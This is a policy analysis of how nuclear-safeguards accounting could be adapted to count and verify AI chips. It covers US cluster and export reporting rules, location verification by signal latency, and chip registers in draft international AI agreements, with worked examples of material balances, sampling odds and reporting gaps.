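Operators typically take a physical inventory once a year. Some power reactors now run for 18 months between refuellings, and inspectors cannot reach the fuel while a reactor is running. In those cases, they rely on a seal that has stayed on the reactor core since the last inventory, and check the fuel when the core is next open.

Within 30 days of the inventory, the state sends a material balance report, which compares the records with what the operator found:

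material unaccounted for = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory

The first three terms give the book inventory, meaning what the area should contain. The closing inventory is what the operator measured.

Suppose a factory that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 950 kg. At the end of the year, the operator measures 347 kg:

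300 + 1,000 − 950 − 347 = 3 kg

Measurement error can produce a gap of 3 kg even if no one stole any plutonium. The operator has to weigh powders, sample liquids and estimate what has stuck to the equipment, and none of these measurements is exact. The IAEA glossary gives the expected uncertainty for this kind of factory as a standard deviation of 0.5%, which is 5 kg for the 1,000 kg that came in. Measurement error alone would then produce a gap of up to 10 kg in either direction about 95% of the time.

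The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb. Someone could steal that much over the year and leave a gap between the records and the count that looks like measurement error. The agency can add up the gaps from several years, because random errors tend to cancel out while repeated thefts accumulate. But errors from a scale that always reads slightly high accumulate too.

### Two hundred missing chips

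Now consider a data centre that opens the year with 10,000 chips, receives 6,000 and records 500 as retired. At the end of the year, its staff count 15,300:

10,000 + 6,000 − 500 − 15,300 = 200 chips

This gap is only 1.3% of the 15,500 chips on the books, but measurement error can't explain it because chips are discrete objects, like sealed fuel assemblies. The IAEA glossary says that for areas that handle only discrete items, the material unaccounted for should be zero and any other result needs investigation.

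The explanation could still be innocent. Staff may have thrown away broken chips without recording it, or sent some out for repair. The supplier may have delivered 5,800 chips instead of 6,000. Nuclear balance reports have a separate line for that possibility.

Serial numbers would make the investigation much easier, since the operator could list which 200 chips were missing and look for them in the records of suppliers, repair shops and other data centres. They would also reveal unrecorded movements that partly cancel out in the total. If 300 chips had left and 100 had arrived without a record, the equation would still give 200.

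An operator who was secretly selling chips would hardly report the gap, though. The operator could claim to have counted 15,500. Inspectors wouldn't need to check them all to expose this, because they could pick serial numbers at random from the list and ask to see those chips. With 230 picks, the chance of choosing at least one of the 200 missing chips is:

1 − (1 − 200 ÷ 15,500)²³⁰ ≈ 95%

If only 20 chips were missing, the same sample would have about a 26% chance of finding one. Small thefts are therefore harder to catch this way, even when every chip has a number.

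Operators could also try to deceive inspectors with substitutes. The IAEA glossary lists dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from other sites among the ways to conceal a diversion. A data centre could put a copied serial number on a cheaper chip, or borrow chips for the day of the count. Inspectors can detect a dummy fuel assembly by measuring its radiation. They might have to ask the operator to run a test calculation on a suspect chip. Counting several sites on the same day would make borrowing harder.

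False retirements may be the easiest trick. If the operator recorded 700 retired chips instead of 500, the balance would come to zero. Under the nuclear rules, a state can't remove material from safeguards just by calling it waste. The IAEA must first determine that the material has been used up, has been diluted until it is useless for nuclear purposes, or has become practically impossible to recover. Exported material stays under safeguards until the receiving state takes responsibility for it. Material that an operator stores as waste leaves the area's inventory but remains under safeguards. Similar rules for chips would require proof of destruction or export before a chip could leave the national total.

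Such proof matters more for chips than for plutonium, because chips are much easier to sell. Plutonium is dangerous to handle and has very few possible buyers. There is a large legal market for used chips, and two hundred H100s fit into 25 standard eight-chip servers. Chips switched off in a warehouse give off no radiation for a detector to find. Much larger numbers can also drop out of view, as when Nvidia couldn't find tens of thousands of chips at Megaspeed's sites.

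### Setting deadlines by how quickly material could become a weapon

An accurate annual balance isn't much use if someone could build a bomb between two inventories. The IAEA therefore bases its detection deadlines on conversion time, the estimated time needed to turn a material into the metal parts of a weapon. The estimate assumes the state already has the necessary factories and has tested its methods. Detection time should roughly match conversion time, according to an IAEA rule quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

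The conversion times below come from the IAEA's 2022 glossary, and the detection goals come from an earlier IAEA glossary. The goals applied to states where the agency had not ruled out undeclared nuclear material or activity. It could accept longer detection times for other states.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
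| The same materials in unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Even these goals leave a gap, because a state could turn stolen plutonium metal into weapon parts in ten days, while the agency aimed to detect the theft within a month. Outsiders also have difficulty judging how often the agency meets its goals. FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, complained that the IAEA's yearly report no longer distinguished between meeting its quantity goals and meeting its timeliness goals.

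A diverted chip needs no conversion, since it works as soon as someone installs and powers it. But a small number of chips can't train a large model quickly. Meta's 16,384 H100s worked on Llama 3 for 54 days. Two hundred H100s would need about 12 years to do the same amount of computing:

16,384 × 54 ÷ 200 ≈ 4,400 days

Any allowance for missing chips would have to apply to the whole country as well as to each site. An agency could reasonably treat 200 missing chips as minor if they came from only one site, but if 82 data centres each lost 200, someone could combine them and repeat Meta's 54 days of training long before the next annual count.

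The table also suggests that inspectors can limit their work by checking only the most dangerous material between annual inventories. A chip agreement could likewise require monthly checks of the newest chips and annual checks of older ones.

### Near-real-time accounting

Annual accounting works badly at the largest plutonium plants. The Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant in northern Japan was designed to separate about 4 tonnes of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel, according to Sekiguchi (2014). At the 1% uncertainty that the glossary gives for plutonium reprocessing:

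annual balance: 4,000 kg × 1% = 40 kg

monthly balance: 4,000 kg ÷ 12 × 1% ≈ 3.3 kg

The uncertainty in the annual balance is five times the 8 kg that the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. A monthly balance would be much more likely to reveal a sudden loss of 8 kg. It would help less against someone who took a little each month, because the errors in the monthly balances would also add up.

Near-real-time accounting applies this idea. The operator keeps detailed records of the material and its movements and shares them with the IAEA almost immediately, so inspectors can draw up a balance much more often than once a year. *Evaluation and development plan of NRTA measurement methods for the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* gives the plant's requirement as one balance a month. An operator can't empty every tank and pipe that often, so some of the inventory must be estimated, and the actual monthly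 uncertainty may be well above 3.3 kg.

The method grew partly out of a study at Japan's older Tokai reprocessing plant. Sawahata, Ikawa and colleagues reported in *An integrated Near-Real-Time Materials Accountancy Safeguards system* that the initial results met the IAEA's goals for quantity and timeliness, and then went on to field tests. Richet (2014) describes in *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1* the method's later use at a Japanese site with four large plutonium facilities, starting with a fuel factory in 1999. Ordinary accounting there would not have given high confidence of detecting a diversion in time.

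It is easier to say how much time and equipment near-real-time accounting takes than how much money. Safeguards talks for Rokkasho began in 1988, five years before construction, and *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* reports that there were no models or guidelines to follow. An international forum spent four years developing recommendations for large reprocessing plants. The IAEA and Japan have run a laboratory at the plant since 2005, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority.

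To save effort, the planners studied letting inspectors use the operator's own instruments. Splitting an instrument's signal would give the inspectors a copy, with authentication to guard against tampering. Under the model agreement, each side generally pays its own costs, but the IAEA pays for any extra measurements or samples its inspectors request.

Near-real-time accounting should be much cheaper for chips. Management software can already list the serial numbers of the chips running in a data centre, without the liquid sampling and estimates of material stuck in pipes that a reprocessing plant needs. It is harder to make sure that the operator hasn't altered the list, though something like Rokkasho's authenticated signals might help. Chips that are switched off or in storage would still need a physical count.

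Ordinary inspections of data centres might not be very expensive either. Baker roughly estimated that inspecting those used for the most compute-intensive AI development would cost about the same as non-proliferation inspections, or less. That estimate covers inspectors and interruptions to the sites, but not developing new verification technology.

### Sites that nobody declared

The accounts can balance perfectly even in a country with a secret weapons programme. Iraq was found after the 1991 Gulf War to have run a large one alongside its open nuclear research, which was under IAEA safeguards. Some of the secret work was close to the safeguarded sites, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. An undeclared site has no opening inventory and no reports, so there is no balance to check.

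The 1972 model agreement allowed special inspections if the IAEA found a state's information inadequate, but in practice it was politically difficult to investigate a suspected secret site under those rules. Baker writes that Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections, and that this drove governments to strengthen the system considerably.

Their main response was the Additional Protocol, whose model text the IAEA adopted in 1997. Besides its stock of nuclear material, a state that accepts it also has to report on much else, such as uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle, and exports of certain equipment and supplies. These supplies include heavy water, which some reactors need to run on natural uranium. Inspectors can also visit more places and face a much lower political barrier to investigating a suspicious site. They still depend partly on tips from national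 intelligence agencies to know where to look.

In a state that has accepted the protocol, the IAEA can also judge whether all nuclear material remains in peaceful use, including any that the government might have failed to declare. It first reached that conclusion for a state in 1999. But the protocol is voluntary, and countries with something to hide have a reason to refuse it.

The protocol supplemented material accounting. IAEA (2014) kept accounting and its on-site verification at the core of safeguards, even as the agency tailored its inspections to each country. Accounting makes it harder to supply a secret site from declared stocks, and the protocol improves the chances of finding a site that gets its material elsewhere.

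A chip agreement would need exporters to report their shipments. If a government secretly filled a data centre with imported chips, those reports could reveal shipments with no matching receipts. Chips made at home would not appear in exporters' reports, so the agreement would also have to cover the output of chip factories.

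## US rules for reporting computing clusters and locating exported chips

American officials have already written reporting rules for companies' chips, although the reports go only to the US government. The rules call for quarterly reports on large computing clusters and monthly reports on some chips sent to countries where officials see a high risk of smuggling. Congress may soon add checks on where exported chips are.

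### The 2023 order and the quarterly proposal

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect reports on large computing clusters, meaning groups of machines networked closely enough to work on one job. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed one would have to report its location and total computing power. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent AI developers a mandatory survey in January 2024, and that September it proposed requiring regular reports (Federal Register, 2024).

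The proposal covered organisations set up under American law, including their foreign branches, so a total based on the reports could have included clusters abroad. A company had to report a cluster if its machines could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second together and had network links faster than 300 gigabits per second. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for clusters and training runs.

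Companies would have sent notices by the 15th of January, April, July and October, including anything they planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. If the notices gave a cluster's capacity at the end of the quarter, the newest figure would never be more than three and a half months old. If the stock of computing capacity doubled every year, that figure would cover at least 82% of the actual capacity. If BIS got the figure only from the answers to its questions, it could be a month older and cover 77%.

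The draft covered the addition of clusters better than their removal. Its introduction mentioned "additions, updates, or changes", but the regulation itself required companies to give notice only when they acquired, developed or came into possession of a cluster. A company that dismantled its only cluster could have reported no activity for seven quarters and then stopped reporting. BIS might never have asked about the closure, because it planned to send questions only after a company reported an activity.

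As far as is known, the rule was never finalized. In November 2024, AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed it as unfinished in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the order behind the rule in January 2025, so there is no record of how well companies would have complied.

BIS estimated that the companies would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports, or about 330 hours each if there were 15 companies. Much of that time would have gone to questions about the safety of AI models, so reporting clusters alone should take less. BIS also called the information extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to store it.

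### One cluster under construction

Suppose a company decides in March to build a cluster of 120,000 GB300s. It installs 20,000 a month from the start of September and finishes at the end of February. The table compares the quarterly notices, assuming they include chip numbers, with a yearly report that gives the stock on 31 December and is due on 15 January.

| Due date | Quarterly notice | Yearly report |
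| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 April | Cluster planned, first chips in September | None due |
| 15 July | Same plan | None due |
| 15 October | 20,000 chips installed | None due |
| 15 January | 80,000 chips installed | 80,000 chips installed |
| 15 April | 120,000 chips installed | None due |
| 15 January | No change | 120,000 chips installed |

The government learns about the cluster four and a half months before the first chip arrives if notices are quarterly, but four and a half months after it arrives if reports are yearly. The first yearly figure also leaves out a third of the finished cluster, and nobody corrects it until more than ten months after the work ends.

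The early warning depends on both the duty to report plans and the quarterly schedule. Even if the yearly report had included plans, the company would have had no plan to report in January, because it didn't decide to build until March.

A company might order 120,000 chips and receive half of them, or cancel the project. A compute declaration that included planned chips would therefore have to list them separately from the ones a country holds.

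### Why a fixed threshold takes in more sites

An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so the number needed to reach the threshold is:

10²⁰ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵) = 50,000 H100s

A GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so 20,000 GB300s would reach the threshold, as would about 160,000 of the slower A100s. The 16,384 H100s that Meta used to train Llama 3 reached only a third of it.

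Better chips can therefore make an exempt site reportable even if the number of chips doesn't increase. Suppose a country has 30 sites with 25,000 H100s each. Every site is at half the threshold, so the government receives no reports. If the owners replace each H100 with a GB300, every site has to report. The reported total rises from zero to about 1.9 million H100e, although the country's capacity has grown only 2.5-fold.

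BIS planned to update the threshold as technology advanced, and noted that this might limit how many companies had to report. But if BIS doubled the threshold, sites between the old and new levels would drop out of the national total while still running. A government that wanted a consistent series would need to estimate the capacity below the threshold, or set the threshold low enough that little capacity falls below it.

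The proposed threshold was also ambiguous, because it didn't specify the number format. An H100 is half as fast at 16-bit arithmetic as at 8-bit, so a company could have argued that it took 100,000 H100s to reach 10²⁰ operations per second. American export rules avoid this with a unit called total processing performance (TPP). It multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers the chip is working with. An H100 scores about 16,000 either way:

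2,000 × 8 = 1,000 × 16 = 16,000

### Caps measured on reporting dates

Export rules have also required companies to report on chips abroad. Such requirements predate AI accelerators. A regulation in eCFR's *High performance computers* requires exporters to report after they ship certain powerful computers to some countries.

The most ambitious of these rules was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published in January 2025 as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and special authorisations for approved data-centre operators. According to the text on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces trade regulations, an operator with "universal" approval could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside a list of favoured countries, and no more than 7% in any one country off the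 list. American operators also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, measured on set reporting dates.

Applying these caps requires a declaration of stock, since nobody can work out a percentage from shipments alone. The caps also grow with the company. An operator with 1 million H100e could put 70,000 of them in one country not on the list, or 140,000 if its total doubled within a year.

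If a cap is measured only on reporting dates, an operator can exceed it between those dates without the reports showing it. Suppose an American operator has 600,000 H100e at home and 400,000 abroad (40% of the total) on one reporting date. It then installs 300,000 more abroad, raising the share abroad to 54%. Before the next reporting date, it adds 200,000 at home, lowering the share to 47%. Both reports show compliance, although the operator was over the limit for part of the period.

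The caps were never tested in practice because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also removed the special authorisation for data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

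### Monthly reports on shipments

The November 2026 rule has its own reporting duty, which is in force. Advanced chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but chips destined for companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers chips under this exemption must file monthly reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

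National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the contents of a report: the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product name, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Reports are due by the first business day of the following month. The rule took effect on 19 November, so the first reports were due on 1 December.

These reports contain enough detail to count chips by vintage and convert them into almost any unit. They are also recent enough that, if a country's stock doubled every year and BIS had a complete running total, a month-old figure would cover about 94% of the actual stock. They also cover chips that an American company ships to its own data centre in one of the five countries, which the UN's arms register would miss.

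Like that register, though, the reports leave out items that arrived before reporting began and still count items that owners have since scrapped. They also leave out chips that other suppliers, such as Huawei, send to the same countries.

Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If Malaysia collects this data and compares it with US records, the two governments could find shipments that only one of them knew about.

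The same American rule restricts renting by requiring a supplier to get a licence if it knows that a data centre will give a company based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, compared with 50,000 for the 2024 cluster threshold. The rule adds linked sites together, so an operator can't stay below the limit by spreading the work over several of them. The 2024 proposal counted sites separately if the connection between them was slow enough.

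### What the Chip Security Act would require

All these reports rely on what companies say, and a smuggler won't report a chip's real destination. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), introduced in May 2025, is meant to make diversion easier to detect. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on advanced chips for export. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they learned that chips might have been diverted.

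A later draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would give companies more choice. It would accept location checks by signal, periodic audits or inventories at the approved site, or periodic certificates from an American company that all its chips are accounted for. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill in March 2026, by a vote of 42–0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

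As of early December 2026, the bill had not become law, but its chances looked good. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. She describes the measure as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which suggests that companies could still choose between the two.

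### Locating a chip by how fast it answers

Erich Grunewald, a researcher on computing policy, explains the signal method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The server measures the delay, which sets a maximum distance from the server to the chip because no signal travels faster than light.

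Suppose a server in Singapore checks a chip that is supposed to be across the border in Johor, and the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds. Light covers about 300,000 km a second, and the signal has to go both ways:

maximum distance = 300,000 × 0.005 ÷ 2 = 750 km

If a chip replies quickly enough to a server in Singapore, it can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. An owner can make a chip look more distant by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer without breaking the identity check. For example, someone who copied the chip's secret key could reply from a computer in Johor while the chip ran in Shenzhen.

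### Chipmakers' objections

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, a House sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it.

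Nvidia's own actions have since weakened the claim that tracking can't be done. On 30 November, the company said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking which chips a customer has and where they are. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is less than 2% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips Nvidia said it had shipped outside China by October 2025. A cooperative customer's chips are also easier to locate than those of a smuggler, who might tamper with the software.

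The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* raises a different objection, that location features would give hackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. A chip that only signs a short reply exposes less than one that accepts outside commands, but even it needs a connection to a server the owner doesn't control. Military and intelligence agencies often keep their most sensitive computers off outside networks, so they would probably refuse that connection.

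Cost seems a weaker objection to the signal method. Infobae reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in September that the signal method was the cheapest permitted option.

### A location signal is not a declaration of stock

A chip's reply shows where that chip is at one moment, but not how many other chips are nearby. To get a total, someone has to start with a list of every chip and account for the ones that don't reply.

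Suppose American suppliers have sent 10,000 chips to Malaysia, and 9,400 of them send signals from there. The other 600 may be broken, switched off, disconnected from the internet or in another country. The signals support a count of at least 9,400, and the shipping records support a count of at most 10,000 from those suppliers. More frequent signals would keep the lower figure up to date but wouldn't locate the other 600. An inspector would have to visit the sites to look for them, so the audits and inventories in the House draft are closer to a compute declaration than the signals are.

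Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before it could connect. If that worked, a chip that stopped verifying its licence would be much less useful to whoever had it, but it could still be in a warehouse and belong in the national total.

The Act would also exclude most of the chips that the United States and China would need to declare to each other. It applies to exported American technology, so it would not cover Huawei's chips in China or chips that stay in the United States, which has 72% of the world's AI computing power by Epoch AI's estimate.

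## Chip registers in draft AI agreements

Researchers have drafted agreements that would cover the chips the Chip Security Act leaves out, including Huawei's chips in China and Nvidia's in the United States. No government is known to have adopted one. The researchers mainly want to enforce limits on AI training, so they ask for a register of individual chips as well as a total.

### Shavit's directory of chip owners

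*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a system for catching anyone who trains a large AI model in breach of agreed rules. Each chip would occasionally save a trace of its work, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. The inspectors could work for a government overseeing its own companies, a rival government or an international body.

Inspectors who sample chips at random from a declared list can't catch training on chips missing from that list. A company that owns 20,000 chips but declares 10,000 could do the forbidden training on the other 10,000, and inspectors would find nothing wrong however many declared chips they checked. Shavit would therefore have chip-making countries account for every chip as it moves through the supply chain, in effect creating a directory of chip owners. Inspectors could compare each owner's declaration with this directory.

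The directory would be a running ledger, built up from production and sales like Epoch AI's estimates but with an owner for each chip. The inspections that back it up would have to grow with the stock. Baker adapted a formula from Shavit for how many chips inspectors must examine. Suppose a country has 5 million chips, a serious violation would tie up 10,000 of them for a year, and inspectors want a 90% chance of examining at least one of those 10,000:

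checks per year = log(1 − 0.9) ÷ log(1 − 10,000 ÷ 5,000,000) ≈ 1,150

If the number of chips doubles and each chip is twice as fast, a violation requires only 5,000 of the 10 million chips, and inspectors need about 4,600 checks. The workload therefore rises in proportion to total capacity, not the number of chips. If capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, as world capacity did recently, inspectors would need about 137,000 checks a year after five years. That would be a lot for one country, but Baker's rough figures imply that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year worldwide in its physical inventories.

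### Baker's rules on where a chip may be

An appendix to Baker's study describes how states could verify a chip register using methods that mostly have nuclear precedents. Baker describes these methods to show that verification could be done, not to recommend a policy.

Each state would tell an international organisation the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip on its territory, and do the same for the machines that make such chips. States would update the information regularly, though Baker doesn't say how often. Chips good enough for a data centre would be allowed only in factories, data centres, storage sites and elimination facilities, or in transit between them for a limited time. Having a large number of these chips anywhere else would itself be a violation, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove what anyone was using them for.

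Inspectors would check the register by random sampling at declared sites. An operator who had secretly sold some chips could claim to have shipped them to another site the day before. Baker's remedy is a minimum holding period. If the period is 30 days and the register shows 2,000 chips arriving on 5 March, an inspector who visits on 20 March and asks for 50 of them should find all 50. Thirty days is only about 2% of a chip design's median frontier life, so the rule would barely affect most data centres. It would be more disruptive for a warehouse that normally ships chips on within days.

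Checking the list can't reveal chips that were never on it, so Baker adds a different kind of inspection. Inspectors count the chips in server rooms, read some of their identifiers and search areas that supposedly contain none. Other inspectors watch the exits in case someone moves chips out of a room before the search reaches it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests reducing recounts by having inspectors count the declared chips once and install security cameras to ensure that none leave. The cameras would keep the count valid, much as a seal on a reactor core does between inventories. This method suits a site that rarely changes its chips better than one that takes deliveries every week.

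### What the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would have states declare

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a full treaty text with deadlines. The United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the development of AI far more capable than people. The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations. The researchers accept that governments aren't willing to sign it today, but states could adopt its chip register without the ban.

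The register covers every set of chips with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s, if the chips are in one place or networked closely enough to work together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. Seven GB300s would exceed the limit. If the limit were based only on computing power, an owner could keep about 100 of Nvidia's H20s off the register, but 16 of them exceed the memory limit.

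Governments would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find these clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit the register to a new international agency. For each cluster, the register would list the location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the equipment that connects them. Governments would have to update the register at least every 90 days. They would also have to give the agency at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of chips, even within one country, and wait for its approval.

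The draft therefore combines a regularly updated register with transfer notices. If a country's stock doubled every year, a 90-day-old register alone would cover 84% of it, and the notices would cover most of the rest. The notices would also arrive before the chips moved, rather than days or weeks afterwards as under New START and nuclear accounting.

Approving every transfer would be a lot of work. By Epoch AI's count, companies sold about 2.7 million AI chips in the third quarter of 2025, or 29,000 a day. If shipments averaged 1,000 chips and each chip moved only once, the agency would have to approve 29 shipments a day. New START's two parties exchanged about six notifications a day, and most needed no approval. Repairs could add many more transfers. If sending a faulty chip to a workshop counts as a transfer, a data centre would have to wait two weeks to send it and would probably keep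 more spares on site.

### One chip from factory to destruction

Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes a GB300 for a data centre in Texas. Under the agreement, monitors would track the chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly. Taiwan probably couldn't sign the agreement as a state. It isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty either, but it accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for chips.

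The agency receives notice of the shipment at least 14 days before the chip leaves for Texas. The agency presumes that sales between members are acceptable, but inspectors may watch the transfer. The chip appears in the next American register, at most 90 days after it is installed.

Four years later, the owner wants to sell the chip to a company in Malaysia. If Malaysia is a member, both governments agree on the route and handover with the agency, and the chip moves from the American register to the Malaysian one. If Malaysia isn't a member, the agency will normally refuse the sale.

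The chip fails in its seventh year, but Malaysia must keep declaring it as a working chip until the agency certifies its destruction. The owner can't destroy it without supervision or sell its parts without permission.

Declaring broken chips as working makes the total slightly too high. If 4% of a country's chips fail each year, roughly the failure rate on Titan, and certification takes six months, about 2% of the chips on its register will be broken at any time. That error seems small enough to accept in order to stop an owner from hiding good chips by calling them broken.

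### Chips sold before the register began

Chips that owners already have are the hardest to register. Shavit conceded in 2023 that governments might be unable to find many of them, but expected these chips to matter less as newer ones overtook them. Scher and colleagues reject this argument because they think the risk comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

Which of them is right depends on what the declaration is for. Governments that only want to compare their capacity could tolerate a gap that would undermine a ban on training. Suppose unregistered chips make up 10% of a country's capacity today. If its total capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, they will make up about 1.5% in two years, so a declared total that omits them will be nearly complete. But those chips could also train more capable models by then. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the number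 of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, the same unregistered chips could in two years train a model that would take nine times as many chips today.

Scher and colleagues would search for the largest clusters first. The table compares their deadlines for bringing clusters under monitoring with the time a cluster of the minimum size would need to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations.

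| Deadline | Clusters to be monitored | Time to reach the ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day 1 | Over 10,000 H100e | 1.2 days |
| Day 10 | Over 1,000 H100e | 12 days |
| Day 100 | Over 100 H100e | 117 days |
| Year 2 | Over 16 H100e | 2 years |

The deadlines closely match how quickly each cluster could be used to break the rules, much like the IAEA's detection goals. The last deadline conflicts with the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to locate every covered cluster. Two years looks more realistic, since Scher and colleagues themselves think clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. Most chips are in a few large facilities, so a national total could be nearly complete long before the search ended.

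Large sites are hard to hide because they use so much power. At 700 watts each, 10,000 H100s draw 7 megawatts before cooling, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres of about that size. Much bigger ones need transmission lines that satellites can see, although a government could disguise one as another heavy user of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter. Inspectors might therefore have to visit smelters to confirm that they are genuine. Detection by power use will become less sensitive as chips become more efficient. If newer chips do 2.5 times as much work per watt, a site drawing the same 7 megawatts could hold 25,000 H100e.

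For smaller sites, investigators would rely more on sales records, inspections and informants. Smuggled chips are a particular problem because their buyers may not want to reveal their suppliers. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. They suggest paying owners to come forward, or offering them cheap electricity in a monitored facility.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat undeclared clusters as one of several violations inspectors must rule out. They point out that a cheating government will choose whichever violation inspectors are least likely to detect. The paper lists whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as the methods governments could use soonest. These methods need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would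 work against a state that chose its staff for loyalty.

### Proving that a chip is gone

An operator can hide a chip especially well by falsely reporting it as destroyed, because the report removes the chip's identifier from the list that inspectors sample from. If the operator secretly sells the chip but leaves it on the register, an inspector may later ask to see it.

Baker suggests having inspectors, backed up by surveillance equipment, watch chips being destroyed. As an alternative, he suggests storing retired chips until they are unusable or obsolete before destroying them, so that any stolen from the elimination facility would be of little value.

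The problem with this idea is that old chips stay useful for years. Six years after the A100 design came out, 10,000 of these chips have a combined capacity of about 3,100 H100e. By Scher and colleagues' figures, they could perform 10²⁴ operations, enough to exceed what the draft agreement's training ban allows, in under four days, or in about a week using slower 16-bit arithmetic.

Storage would work better for a declaration meant only to compare national capacity. If a country's capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, a batch of stored chips equal to 5% of that capacity would equal about 0.3% three years later. But inspectors would have to keep checking the warehouse throughout, whereas they could watch the chips being shredded in an afternoon. Supervised destruction looks cheaper and safer, provided inspectors first confirm that the chips are genuine.

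Compulsory storage would also give owners a reason not to report retirements. At the December 2025 rent of $2.10 an hour, a fully used H100 would bring in about $18,400 a year before costs. An owner who no longer had room for the chip would rather sell it than store it. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, which would give owners some compensation for handing them over.

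More working chips will probably leave a country's stock through sale than through destruction, and a sale abroad is easy to verify only if the buyer's government also keeps a register. Suppose only the United States and China exchange declarations. An American company sells 50,000 used H100s to a buyer in a third country, and the American total falls by 50,000. China can't tell whether the chips left, and the United States can't tell whether the buyer later sold them on to China. The two governments would need import records from the third country, or a rule that the seller keeps declaring a chip until another government confirms its arrival.

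Owners could also sell chips in small lots. If a company sold 1,000 H100s evenly to 100 unconnected buyers, each would have ten, too few to require registration under the MIRI draft. The draft forbids splitting up a cluster to evade the rules, but otherwise governments need only make reasonable efforts to notice if someone reassembles loose chips. Scher and colleagues decided against registering every chip because they expect few to be unaccounted for once governments have listed the covered clusters. That may be true at first, but less so once large companies start selling off their H100s.

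### Whether the threshold should rise or fall

The US Commerce Department would probably have raised its 2024 reporting threshold in any update, but Scher and colleagues might have to lower theirs. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a limit of 16 H100e would have to drop to about five after one year and below two after two years to give the same protection. By then it would cover some ordinary workstations. This is one reason their draft also restricts research into better algorithms.

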